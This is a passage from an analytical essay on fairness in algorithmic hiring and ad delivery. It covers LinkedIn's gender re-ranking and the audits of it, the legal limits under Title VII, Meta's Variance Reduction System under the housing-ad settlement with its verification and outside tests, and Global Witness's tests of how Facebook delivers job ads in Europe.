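| 4 | 865 | 6 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 851 | 14 | 0.67, with men now worse off |

The shadow price of moving from two missing women to one is 1 point, because a woman who scored 79 replaces a man who scored 80. Closing the gap completely takes another 6 points, because a woman who scored 76 replaces a man who scored 82. The shadow price rises because each further swap adds a lower-scoring woman and removes a higher-scoring man than the previous one.

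The weighted formula leads to the same choices. With λ below 1, the platform keeps two women. Between 1 and 6 it includes three, and above 6 it includes all four. A platform that sets λ at 3, perhaps as its estimate of the legal risk, gets an impact ratio of 0.64, well below four-fifths.

A limit and a weight can produce different rankings when applied across many searches. Suppose that in another search the fourth-best woman scores 50 and would again replace a man with 82. LinkedIn's limit requires the swap, at a loss of 32 points, while a platform with λ at 10 would not make it. Women get the same representation in every search under a limit, but the recruiter's loss varies. A weight caps the loss per woman but protects women least in searches where their scores trail furthest, which may be where the model's scores for them are least accurate.

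### The test on live recruiters

For three weeks in 2018, LinkedIn ran a randomised experiment with hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users. Half saw re-ranked results and half saw results in order of score. A search counted as representative if neither gender fell below its minimum at any place in the list. Re-ranking raised the share of representative searches from 33% to 95%.

Geyik and colleagues also reported a measure called MinSkew. For each gender, they divided its share of the first 100 results by its target share and took the natural logarithm, so zero means the two shares are equal. MinSkew is the lower of the two genders' values. Its average rose from −0.259 to −0.011, which means the worse-off gender went from about 77% of its target share to about 99%.

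The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates accepted each changed by no more than 1%, and neither change was statistically significant. LinkedIn then extended re-ranking to all Recruiter users.

This is good evidence that better balance did not cause a large commercial loss, though a loss of a fraction of a percent could have gone undetected. It is weaker evidence of a benefit to women, because Geyik and colleagues reported the relative change in messages but did not split it by gender, and a message is only an early step towards a job. LinkedIn's motives were also partly commercial. Its customers had shown keen interest in finding diverse candidates, so part of the return came from demand for the product rather than from avoided lawsuits.

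### LinkedIn's change of standard

In August 2022 LinkedIn added "Diversity Nudges". Recruiter would alert users when a search produced an unbalanced pool and suggest skills, locations or companies to add to the filters (Thier, 2022, *Corporate America is still too male*). Unlike the re-ranker, the nudges can widen the pool, and they leave the choice to the recruiter.

LinkedIn then made "predictive parity" the default standard for models that distribute scarce opportunities, as described in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023). Under this standard, a given score should correspond to the same real chance of success for every group. For example, if 20 of 100 qualified candidates are women, a model whose scores are equally accurate for both sexes can meet the standard even if few women rank near the top. The paper puts re-ranking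 in a separate category, "product equity", which covers deliberate efforts to make outcomes more equal.

LinkedIn's engineers tested the new standard on People Also Viewed, a feature that suggests profiles to visit. Women formed more connections than men with the same score, so the model was underrating women. They first tried to fix this without using gender, by adding or selecting other features, but the best attempt only reduced the gap from 13.3% to 10.7%. Adjusting scores by gender closed the gap in offline tests. In a live test, the adjustment raised activity on the suggested profiles by 2%, and the rate at which women accepted connection requests rose from 20.3% to 23.4%.

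This result matters for the ten-place example, where the 7-point loss from re-ranking assumes that the scores are right. If the model underrates every woman by 5 points, the two women who entered the list should have scored 84 and 81, more than the men they replaced, and re-ranking gains 3 points. A platform that finds a disparity should therefore check the accuracy of its scores before it concludes that balance reduces relevance.

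### An audit from outside

In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) evaluated the system without LinkedIn's knowledge. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they ran 78 searches and collected data on about 26,000 candidates. They inferred gender mostly from first names, and the results matched manual labels for 95% of the 5,700 profiles they checked.

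Average MinSkew was −0.360 over the first 25 results and −0.213 over the first 100, far from the −0.011 that LinkedIn had reported. In the 12 searches with the most complete data, women were consistently under-represented near the top. When the auditors repeated a search on later days, women were about 7 percentage points more likely than men to have dropped out of the first 25 and the first 50.

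MinSkew is negative whichever gender is under-represented, so a negative value alone does not show bias against women. If women make up 30% of a large pool and the ranking ignores gender, chance alone produces an average MinSkew of about −0.22 over 25 places. Under the 2018 limits, MinSkew for such a pool could not fall below about −0.07. The audit therefore suggests that those limits no longer governed the top of the lists, but only part of the measured skew is evidence of bias against women. The 12 most complete searches were also mostly for technical jobs. In broader searches, men were under-represented near the top for roles such as human resources manager and interior designer.

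Behzad and colleagues concluded that LinkedIn probably still used some form of re-ranking, because the imbalance faded further down the lists. That inference is weak because any list approaches the balance of its pool near its end, and several of these pools held fewer than 200 people. They also had to use Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version that hides members outside the user's extended network and may rank differently from the full product. They found no consistent pattern when they compared white candidates with everyone else, but their method of inferring race was much less reliable.

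### Using the curve to find an alternative

The numbers of women and relevance totals in the earlier table form a trade-off curve, which shows the most relevance available at each level of disparity. A platform can draw a similar curve for whole models. That curve helps with the third step of a disparate impact claim, where the claimant looks for a less discriminatory alternative.

Suppose a job board trains four models:

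| Model | Accuracy | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0% | 0.70 |
| B | 79.8% | 0.85 |
| C | 78.0% | 0.90 |
| D | 77.5% | 0.80 |

Model D is worse than B on both accuracy and the ratio, so the board can discard it. If the board uses A, a claimant will point to B, which raises the ratio by 0.15 and loses only a fifth of a percentage point of accuracy. The board could much more easily defend refusing to move from B to C, which loses nine times as much accuracy for a third of the improvement in the ratio.

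The curve also shows a weakness of the weighted formula. Suppose a fifth model has 78.9% accuracy and a ratio of 0.86. A board that requires a ratio of at least 0.86 would choose it over C, but no weight would select it, because either B or C scores higher at every value of λ. A board that searches only by adjusting weights can therefore miss an alternative that a claimant's expert might find.

*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing different families of models before fine-tuning any of them, which makes a basic search affordable for smaller organisations. The paper deals with mortgage lending, where a model approves or refuses each applicant. It also cites earlier work in which a change to the training process narrowed racial gaps in mortgage approvals by 13% without loss of accuracy. A recruiting site has a harder task,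 because the disparity in a ranking depends on how far down the recruiter reads. It would need a separate curve for the first ten results, the first 25, and so on.

### Is it lawful to correct a ranking by sex?

In the re-ranked list of ten, the lowest-scored man has 84 and the lowest-scored woman has 76. This is very similar to what Title VII prohibits, which is adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by group. The ban applies to referring candidates as well as selecting them (U.S. Code, 2011). Congress added it in 1991, when the Department of Labor was converting scores on a general aptitude test into rankings within racial groups. Such a conversion by gender would produce the re-ranked list, which consists of the top tenth of the women and the top tenth of the men.

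LinkedIn could argue that its members do not take a test, and that a score which partly predicts replies to messages is not a test result. The clause does not clearly settle this, and no court appears to have ruled on a re-ranker like LinkedIn's. But the general ban on disparate treatment would still apply, and Title VII protects men too. The man who scored 82 would have appeared in the first ten if he had been a woman with the same score. The iTutorGroup applicant obtained the same kind of evidence by changing only her date of birth.

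Under *Ricci v. DeStefano*, an employer may take such a step if it has a strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose a disparate impact claim. The ten-place list could not provide that evidence, because a random draw from the same pool would include two women or fewer about 15% of the time. Thousands of searches might reveal a clear gap, but the Supreme Court held that a statistical gap alone is not enough. The employer also needs strong evidence that its practice is not job-related, or that it has refused an equally valid alternative with less disparate impact.

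Defenders of re-ranking can reply that it is part of designing a fair process. New Haven discarded exam results after seeing them, when firefighters had already spent months studying. LinkedIn set its rule in advance, promised nobody a particular rank, and let recruiters keep scrolling. This reply answers the objection to changing rules late, but not the objection to unequal treatment. The re-ranker still uses each candidate's sex when filling places, and setting a rule in advance doesn't make it lawful, since an employer could also set an unlawful age cut-off in advance.

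The argument from design is stronger for changes that apply to everyone equally. Behzad and colleagues explain that LinkedIn's score combined estimates of whether a candidate was qualified and whether they would respond. LinkedIn could give the response estimate less weight for both men and women, so that no candidate's place would depend on their sex. This change also has a drawback, because recruiters would probably get fewer replies per message. The current federal government is also hostile even to neutral changes made to improve balance.

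Gottfredson, in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*, argued that the law puts employers in a bind, because valid and unbiased tests often produce a disparate impact that only unlawful preferences can remove. A platform faces the same problem if its score measures ability to do the job well. It has more options if the score also rewards quick replies, since it can change what the score predicts. But neutral changes may not be enough. In the People Also Viewed experiment, only the use of gender closed the gap, and the statute has no exception for adjustments that make a test more accurate. LinkedIn made that adjustment to a networking feature, and using gender in Recruiter would be much riskier.

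### What candidates, recruiters and employers want

For *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, Kaya and Bogers (2025) interviewed 40 people connected with Jobindex, which employs Kaya and owns Denmark's largest job portal. They were ten recruiters, 16 other employees, nine job seekers and five employers. Jobindex's software suggests candidates to its in-house recruiters, who contact them on behalf of employers.

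Nearly all the interviewees put qualifications first, and many said that sex, age and origin should then make no difference. People from all four groups also wanted a shortlist to reflect the mix of qualified candidates, which is the target LinkedIn chose. Only one interviewee fully supported equal quotas. The first two preferences conflict, as they do in the law. In the ten-place example, ignoring sex gives women two places, while reflecting the pool requires four.

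The groups differed more on what else they wanted. Job seekers asked for clear advertisements and for reasons when an employer rejected them, and four of the nine wanted diverse lists. Recruiters were more aware of how much the order matters, and one admitted losing concentration around the twentieth CV. Some employers and sales staff counted fit with the company's culture as part of fairness, and two sales managers wanted small companies to be offered candidates as good as those large ones get. In a separate survey of 246 job seekers, 30% reported unfair treatment, most often because of age, which LinkedIn's gender re-ranking did not address.

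These are the views of a small group in one country, and the job seekers had volunteered to discuss discrimination. The interviews still show why a platform cannot simply average everyone's preferences. Jobindex employees described customers who did not want applicants close to retirement or women with small children. A system that learned from those customers' choices would give them the applicants they wanted, but it would break the law.

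## Housing advertisements on Facebook: a settlement built into the auction

In January 2023, Facebook's owner Meta agreed with the US government on numerical targets for housing advertisements, which a federal court could enforce. LinkedIn, by contrast, had set its own target for balance and could change it at any time. Meta's targets cover ad delivery, which is how the platform chooses who within an advertiser's audience sees an ad. The dispute had begun five years earlier with a different complaint, about the menus that advertisers used.

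### From targeting to delivery

On 27 March 2018, four non-profit fair housing organisations sued Facebook in New York. They alleged that its advertising categories facilitated unlawful housing discrimination, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Fair Housing Alliance v. Facebook*. The parties settled a year later. From December 2019, Facebook no longer offered housing advertisers targeting options that described a protected group or were closely related to one. It also published current housing advertisements in a searchable library, so people could look for homes that the delivery system had not shown them. Advertisers could still use a modified version of Lookalike Audiences, renamed Special Ad Audiences.

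None of this changed how Facebook delivered advertisements. *Discrimination through Optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) had already shown that, even with neutral targeting, Facebook delivered advertisements to audiences skewed by sex and race. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the 2019 study was the first to use paired advertisements to separate the platform's choices from the advertiser's.

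Suppose a landlord advertises two flats to the same audience, at the same time and with the same budget. Women make up 65% of the people who see one advertisement and 45% of those who see the other. The landlord's settings are identical and the number of women online affects both advertisements equally, so the gap must come from how the system responds to the content. However, the comparison does not show what share of women would be right, so a legal target for delivery needs a separate baseline.

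The Department of Housing and Urban Development had filed its own complaint in August 2018, about both targeting and delivery, and formally charged Facebook in March 2019. Facebook chose to have a federal court decide the case. The government and the company postponed the lawsuit for three years while they negotiated. In June 2022 the Justice Department filed its complaint and a settlement on the same day. The complaint alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on users' sex and race to predict which advertisements were relevant to them (U.S. Department of Justice, *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*). Meta denied any wrongdoing. No court ruled on the allegations or on whether Section 230 protected the delivery system.

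### What Meta agreed to

Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed, according to the department's web page on the case, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* More importantly, Meta had to stop offering Special Ad Audiences for housing and build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which brings the mix of sex and estimated race among the people shown an advertisement closer to that of its eligible audience.

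The two sides had until December 2022, later extended to January, to agree on how much VRS had to achieve. If they failed, the settlement would lapse and both would return to their earlier legal positions. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement*, the US Attorney in Manhattan promised to resume the lawsuit if that happened. In exchange for an agreement, the government gave up its existing Fair Housing Act claims over these practices and promised not to sue over related allegations during the settlement's four-year term.

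If Meta had missed a target, it would at first have had only to explain the failure and propose a remedy. The government could begin the settlement's dispute procedure over the targets only after Meta had failed in two consecutive four-month periods, and that procedure started with more negotiation. Meta also proposed and paid the outside reviewer, although the government had to consent to the choice.

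Meta went further than the settlement required. It also withdrew Special Ad Audiences for employment and credit advertisements, a change Cormican (2022) announced for the company in *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers*. It later extended VRS to both categories, though without legally binding targets.

### How VRS changes a bid

Whenever a user is about to see an advertisement on Facebook, Meta runs an auction among the advertisers whose audiences include that user. Advertisers usually set only a budget, and Meta bids for each user on their behalf. It gives each advertisement a score:

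Total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will take the action the advertiser wants, such as clicking. The quality score covers the advertisement's content, including its image and text. A difference in predicted click rates can therefore decide which of two equally eligible people learns about a flat.

VRS multiplies the bid. Suppose an advertisement for a flat has a bid of $5 and a quality score of 0.02, and its strongest rival has a total value of 0.11 for both users below. So far, women make up a smaller share of the people the advertisement has reached than of its eligible audience.

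| | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated action rate | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Total value before VRS | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| VRS multiplier | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Total value after VRS | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Before VRS, the advertisement wins the auction to reach the man and loses the auction to reach the woman. Applying both multipliers reverses these results. If VRS instead only raised the bid for the woman, both people would see the advertisement, and if it only lowered the bid for the man, neither would. All three options make the audience less male, but they differ greatly in how many people see the advertisement.

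A machine learning model determines whether to adjust a bid up or down. It receives the advertisement's latest demographic measurements and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's sex or race. This gives Meta a better defense against a claim of disparate treatment than LinkedIn, whose re-ranker uses each candidate's inferred sex. The defense is incomplete because the summary must contain information that correlates with sex and race. Otherwise, the model could not identify which users would bring the audience closer to its target.

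### The formulas

The baseline is the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one advertisement of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Each person counts in proportion to how many advertisements they saw in that time. An impression is one display of an advertisement. For each group,

Eligible ratio = impressions of all advertisements shown to the group's eligible members in 30 days ÷ impressions shown to the whole eligible audience

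Delivery ratio = impressions of this advertisement shown to the group ÷ all its impressions

Variance = ½ × the sum over all groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

"Variance" here means the share of impressions that would have to move between groups for the two sets of ratios to match, which differs from its usual meaning in statistics.

Suppose 50,000 women and 50,000 men are eligible for an advertisement. Over the past month the women saw 600 advertisements each and the men 400. The eligible ratio for women is then 60%, because they received 30 million of the 50 million impressions. If the new advertisement gets 10,000 impressions and 4,500 go to women, its delivery ratio for women is 45%. The variance is

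½ × (|0.60 − 0.45| + |0.40 − 0.55|) = 0.15

Matching the baseline exactly would require moving 1,500 impressions from men to women. Moving 500 would reduce the variance to 10%, the looser of the settlement's two limits.

For race, the settlement uses four groups, and the single figure can hide a good deal:

| Group | Eligible ratio | Delivery ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 15% | 9% | 6 points |
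| Hispanic | 20% | 17% | 3 points |
| White | 55% | 64% | 9 points |
| Other | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

The differences add up to 18 points, so the variance is 9% and the advertisement passes. Yet black users received only 60% of their eligible share, while white users received 116% of theirs. The impact ratio is 60 divided by 116, or 0.52, which is far below four-fifths. A group that makes up 10% of the eligible audience could receive no impressions and the advertisement would still meet the 10% limit. The measure therefore protects small minorities less well than large groups, such as men and women.

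The baseline also depends on the advertiser's choices. If a landlord advertises only around a mostly white suburb, VRS aims for a mostly white audience. LinkedIn's re-ranker depended on the recruiter's filters in the same way.

### Estimating race from a surname and postcode

Users report their sex in their profiles, but Meta does not store their race. It estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines two facts about a person:

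P(race | surname, postcode) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(postcode | race)

Suppose 65% of people with a certain surname are white, 30% are black and 5% belong to other groups. One of them lives in a postcode that is home to 4 in 10,000 black Americans and 1 in 10,000 members of every other group. Multiplying each group's surname share by its postcode rate per 10,000 gives 0.65 for white, 1.2 for black and 0.05 for the rest. Dividing each by their total of 1.9 gives a 34% probability that the person is white, 63% that they are black and 3% that they belong to another group.

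Meta assigns people to the most probable group, using a threshold of 50%, so it would count this person as black. If the probabilities are right, it misclassifies 37% of the people with that surname and postcode. The errors follow residential patterns. If a black tenant with the same surname moves to a postcode that is home to only 0.5 in every 10,000 black Americans, the estimated probability that the tenant is black falls to 18%, and Meta counts the tenant as white. The Fair Housing Act is meant to help people like this tenant, who move into mostly white areas.

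Errors like these can make a disparity look smaller. If two groups are equal in size and one receives 66% of impressions, the true variance is 16%. If the method misclassifies a fifth of each group as the other, the measured split is 59.6% to 40.4%, so the measured variance is 9.6% and the advertisement passes. Real errors are less symmetrical and can enlarge a gap, but Imana and colleagues warn that a system that ignores them may understate disparities.

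Meta also adds random noise to its counts by race so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race. Imana and colleagues question the need for this, because BISG is public and anybody who knows a person's surname and postcode can already make the same estimate. Meta can also attribute any discrepancy that an outside auditor finds to the noise.

### Targets and verified results

The targets apply to what the settlement's documents call coverage, the share of housing advertisements whose variance stays within 10% and within 5%. They rose in three stages during 2023. For advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, for example, the share whose variance by sex stayed within 10% had to reach 82.6% by April, 87.2% by August and 91.7% by December, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's letter to the court, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc. f/k/a Facebook, Inc* (2023).

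The consultancy Guidehouse reviewed the results every four months. The table combines two editions of its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification*, dated 1 March 2024 and October 2024.

| Impressions | Measure | Target | Sept–Dec 2023 | May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 | Sex, within 10% | 90.2% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| At least 300 | Sex, within 5% | 78.3% | 83.8% | 86.3% |
| At least 300 | Estimated race, within 10% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
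| At least 300 | Estimated race, within 5% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 64.0% |
| More than 1,000 | Sex, within 10% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| More than 1,000 | Sex, within 5% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| More than 1,000 | Estimated race, within 10% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| More than 1,000 | Estimated race, within 5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in both periods, and Guidehouse also verified compliance for the four months between them. The margin by which Meta beat its race target grew from about one percentage point to nearly four, so it did more than the minimum. About one housing advertisement in six still exceeded the 10% limit for race in mid-2024, which the settlement permitted.

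### What the reviewer could not check

Guidehouse recalculated every figure and found no difference from Meta's. That confirms Meta's arithmetic but not its data, because Guidehouse had only Meta's totals for each advertisement and no data on individual users. It therefore built an artificial dataset of users and advertisements and compared the results of Meta's procedures with its own.

This testing led Meta to discover a fault in the software that samples the eligible audience. Meta normally requests 6,000 users per sample, but in late 2023 about one sample in ten contained less than three-quarters of the number requested. Guidehouse had sampling data for only the last five weeks of the four-month period and extrapolated to the rest. It concluded that the fault was too small to affect compliance, and by mid-2024 the samples were meeting the expected standard.

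Guidehouse treated 385 users as an adequate sample because a random sample of that size normally estimates a group's share to within 5 percentage points. But the stricter variance limit is also 5 points, so the sampling error could be as large as the limit itself. A sample of 6,000 narrows the margin to about 1.3 points, so this is a concern only for the few samples that were much smaller.

Guidehouse also found that the results depended on the 50% threshold for assigning race, but accepted the threshold because it was standard practice. It judged that the privacy noise was unlikely to have made Meta's results look better, because more advertisements were just under the limits than just over them, so noise would tend to move more of them over a limit than under it. Some impressions were missing from the calculations, for example when Meta did not know a user's sex or postcode, but Guidehouse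 found too few of these to change the outcome.

According to Imana and colleagues, the reviewer ran no test advertisements and received no information on costs. It could confirm that the reported audiences were balanced enough, but could not determine what advertisers paid for that balance or how many people saw their advertisements.

### Running the same advertisement with and without VRS

To fill that gap, Imana and colleagues ran identical advertisements with and without the housing label, since Meta applies VRS to any advertisement that the advertiser labels as housing. Leaving the label off a real housing advertisement would have broken Meta's rules, so they advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product instead.

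The researchers built audiences of 30,000 people from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women. Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people it reaches, but it reports their region. They therefore listed only black voters in some regions and only white voters in others, and inferred race from location. Each advertisement ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions on average. The researchers tested six advertisements separately for sex and race on three audiences each, which made 36 pairs.

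VRS reduced variance for race from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs, and to below 5% in 15 of them. It had much less effect on sex, because variance was already below 5% without VRS in 15 of the 18 pairs. If real housing advertisements behave similarly, many of those that met the target for sex would have met it without VRS.

The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average audience of the advertisements that used VRS. This method is partly circular, because it assumes that VRS hits its target. They also checked the estimates against the audience Meta had matched from the voter lists, which was about 43% black and 45% male because Meta had found accounts for some groups more often than for others. The estimates were 42% black and 45% male.

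On average, VRS also reduced the number of people an advertisement reached by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. A landlord whose advertisement would have reached 10,000 people would reach about 9,000 with VRS on the same budget.

In the six pairs with the hair product, the audience without VRS leaned towards black users and women. With VRS, fewer of them saw the advertisement, as expected, but in four pairs the number of white users or men also fell. In a fifth, one group's numbers fell sharply without a matching rise in the other's. This is levelling down, in which a disparity shrinks because the better-off group loses and nobody else gains. The results also show that VRS does not favour disadvantaged groups. If an advertisement for an affordable flat attracted mostly black users, VRS would steer it away from them in the same way.

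These were small tests in one state, and none advertised a home. The two copies in each pair went to separate audiences to keep them from bidding against each other, so competition from other advertisers may have differed. The housing label may also do more than turn on VRS, since Meta lists other changes for advertisements in such categories, including a fixed age range and a minimum location radius. The researchers gave both copies the same targeting, which removes most of that concern but would not reveal a hidden effect of the label on the auction. The paper contains no response from Meta to its findings.

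Imana and colleagues also labelled the hair product as an employment and then as a credit advertisement, two categories where Meta uses VRS voluntarily. Black users made up 60–65% of the audience without VRS, 43–44% with the housing label, and 55–60% with the employment and credit labels. Variance stayed above 10% with the employment and credit labels. The test involved only one product and three audiences, but it suggests that Meta reduced disparities much more where a court could enforce a numerical target.

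### What the targets leave out

The settlement's measure is based on impressions, not the number of people who see an advertisement. If an advertisement appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, half of its impressions go to women. If the baseline is also half women, the variance is zero, even though 100 times as many men have seen the advertisement. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see it.

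The settlement also counts every advertisement equally, regardless of audience size. The 81% target for race allows 19% of advertisements to exceed the limit, and Meta may choose which. In the researchers' sample of nearly 33,000 political advertisements with 1.3 billion total impressions, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of the impressions. A platform could therefore meet the target while leaving most of its impressions uncorrected.

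Imana and colleagues present this as a possibility and have no evidence that Meta did it. The Guidehouse results are weak evidence against it, because advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions met the limits more often than the wider group with at least 300. But the category above 1,000 includes advertisements with 1,100 impressions and advertisements with a million, so the results cannot rule out special treatment for the very largest. Separate targets for small and large advertisers would settle the question.

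Finally, the settlement does not prevent levelling down. Suppose an advertisement for a flat reaches 600 men and 400 women, and the baseline is equal numbers of each. If everyone sees the advertisement once, Meta could bring the variance to zero by reaching 500 men and 500 women, or by dropping 200 men and reaching 400 of each.

Levelling down can help women in housing when people compete for the same home. If only one flat is available and every viewer is equally likely to get it, dropping 200 men from the audience raises the chance that a woman gets it from 40% to 50%. The argument is much weaker for a mortgage lender or a landlord with many vacancies, where one person's success does not shut out another, so men lose information without any gain to women. Imana and colleagues recommend that future settlements address the risk of levelling down, for example by requiring that an advertisement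 receive at least as many impressions as it would have without the correction.

### Splitting the budget

Balancing delivery might unavoidably raise costs, just as each swap by LinkedIn's re-ranker reduced relevance. Imana and colleagues tested this by comparing one $20 campaign under VRS with a much simpler method, in which they split $20 equally among four campaigns, for black men, black women, white men and white women, and combined the results.

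In the large majority of 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in every group at a lower cost per person. So at least part of the cost of VRS came from Meta's design rather than from the goal of balance. The split campaigns probably did better because a separate budget guarantees spending on each group but still lets the system find the cheapest viewers within it.

Splitting also has problems. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, because some groups cost more to reach. Each added characteristic also multiplies the number of campaigns. Most advertisers do not know the race of their audience, so Meta would have to estimate it, with the same errors as before, and split the budget for them. The researchers offer the method as evidence that something better than VRS exists, not as a finished replacement.

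Splitting the budget by race would also raise a legal difficulty that the paper does not resolve. A budget reserved for black users sorts people by race more openly than VRS does, and a user who missed an ad because their group's budget had run out could claim disparate treatment. The government accepted VRS in a settlement, but it has never approved budget-splitting. The result is still useful to a claimant looking for a less discriminatory alternative, because it weakens any argument that less disparity must mean fewer viewers.

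### After June 2026

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026 without a further ruling, because both Meta's obligations and the court's power to enforce them lasted only for the settlement's term. Neither the end of oversight on that date nor Meta's continued use of VRS has been confirmed. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports, the latest from October 2024. ConductAtlas (2026), an archive of companies' policy pages, recorded that Meta still had a special category for housing advertisements in September 2026. That category also controls targeting, so its presence does not show that VRS still adjusts bids.

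If the obligations did lapse, Meta has less reason to bear the cost of VRS. A platform that treats disparity as a financial cost would now accept more of it. Judging by the employment and credit tests, Meta might keep running VRS voluntarily, but with variance above 10%.

Meta would still face some legal risk. The government's promise not to sue lasted only as long as the settlement, and it never bound private claimants or states. For example, a Washington, D.C. court allowed the Equal Rights Center's suit over college advertisements to proceed. Brookings links that suit to research at Princeton, where three of the four researchers who tested VRS are based. Outside audits can therefore make a claim more likely even when no regulator is monitoring the platform.

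### Who paid and who gained

Meta paid the penalty, the reviewer's fees and the cost of building VRS, and it gave up Special Ad Audiences. But it is not clear that Meta lost revenue on each advertisement. When a landlord spends a fixed budget, Meta collects the same amount whether the advertisement reaches 10,000 people or 9,000. The landlord bears the loss of reach but cannot see it, because Meta does not report how VRS changed the bids. If the average loss in the tests applied to all housing advertisements, housing advertisers' combined losses would exceed the penalty once they had spent about $1.2 million.

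In return, Meta avoided a trial and a possible ruling against its delivery system, which earns money from every kind of advertisement. Avoiding both was probably worth far more than $115,054 to a company of its size. The government got a change to delivery that it might not have won in court, and regular public evidence that Meta was meeting the targets.

The gain to home seekers is harder to establish. Groups that the system had under-served received a larger share of impressions, and the tests suggest the change was substantial for race. But a larger share of a smaller audience can mean fewer people, as it did for some groups in the hair product tests. Neither the Guidehouse reports nor the experiments measured how many more black or Hispanic users saw a home, applied for it or moved in.

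## Job advertisements on Facebook before European equality bodies

Meta's enforceable targets covered only housing advertisements in the United States. In Europe, campaigners tested how Facebook delivered job advertisements and took the results to equality bodies, the public institutions that EU countries must maintain to promote equal treatment. Two of these bodies ruled against Meta in 2025. They had to decide whether a lopsided audience proves discrimination, since an advertisement for mechanics might reach mostly men because most trained mechanics are men.

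### Pairing jobs with similar requirements

An earlier American audit, *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021), addressed that problem by advertising pairs of real jobs that required similar qualifications but differed in the proportion of women who held them. A system based only on qualifications would show both advertisements to the same mix of men and women, while one that learned from past behaviour might reproduce the existing gender imbalance.

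| Job | Fewer women | More women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's: 2% of drivers | Instacart: over 50% of drivers |
| Software engineer | Nvidia: 19% of all employees | Netflix: 35% of technical staff |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive: 17.9% in car dealerships generally | Reeds Jewelers: 62% in jewellery shops generally |

The two advertisements in each pair ran at the same time, with neutral text and images, to the same audience of roughly equal numbers of men and women. Each pair ran on three such audiences, which made nine comparisons on each platform. Facebook showed a statistically significant gap in all nine. The Domino's advertisement, for example, reached an audience with a larger share of men than the Instacart one did. LinkedIn showed a significant gap in only one comparison, which barely crossed the threshold. A perfectly neutral system would produce at least one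 significant gap in nine tests about 37% of the time.

The result for LinkedIn is weaker than it looks, because LinkedIn did not report viewers' gender. The researchers inferred it from viewers' counties, and LinkedIn hid counties with very few viewers, so they lost between 31% and 44% of the impressions in the runs they broke down. In one of these runs, women made up 49% of the known audience for Domino's and 54% for Instacart. The test divides that gap by the variation expected from chance:

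Z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two shares of women, s is the share in both audiences combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of impressions. With 474 and 426 impressions of known gender, the absolute value of Z is about 1.6, below the threshold of 1.96. With 2,000 impressions for each advertisement, the same gap would have given about 3.4. The audit could therefore have missed gaps of around five percentage points on LinkedIn.

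The researchers also varied the advertising objective. They first chose "conversion", which directs the advertisement to people likely to act on it. When they chose "reach", which is meant to show it to as many people as possible, the gaps narrowed but stayed significant in seven of nine comparisons. An employer's choice of objective can therefore add to the skew, but Imana and colleagues attributed the skew that remained under "reach" to Facebook.

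The method depends on how well the jobs match. Engineers at Nvidia and Netflix may need different skills, and the figure for Domino's came from a British pay report, although the advertisements ran in North Carolina. Men and women may also differ in how much each employer interests them, which would help explain the skew but would not mean that they differ in qualifications.

### Global Witness's tests

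Global Witness, a campaign group based in Britain, advertised real vacancies on Facebook, chose clicks as the goal, and let the algorithm decide who saw the ads. In its British test in 2021, 96% of the people who saw a mechanic's job were men and 95% of those who saw a nursery nurse's job were women. The group asked Facebook to explain the results and complained to British regulators. According to its *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023), Facebook gave no explanation.

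In 2023 the group ran advertisements in the Netherlands, France and four other countries. It took the vacancies from the job site Indeed and used neutral pictures and wording, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an interview with a lawyer for the Dutch complainants. Its only targeting instruction was to reach adults who lived in the country where the advertisement ran or had recently been there.

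| Country | Shown mostly to men | Shown mostly to women |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Mechanic, 96%; chef, 79% | Receptionist, 97% |
| France | Pilot, 85% | Childcare worker, 94% |

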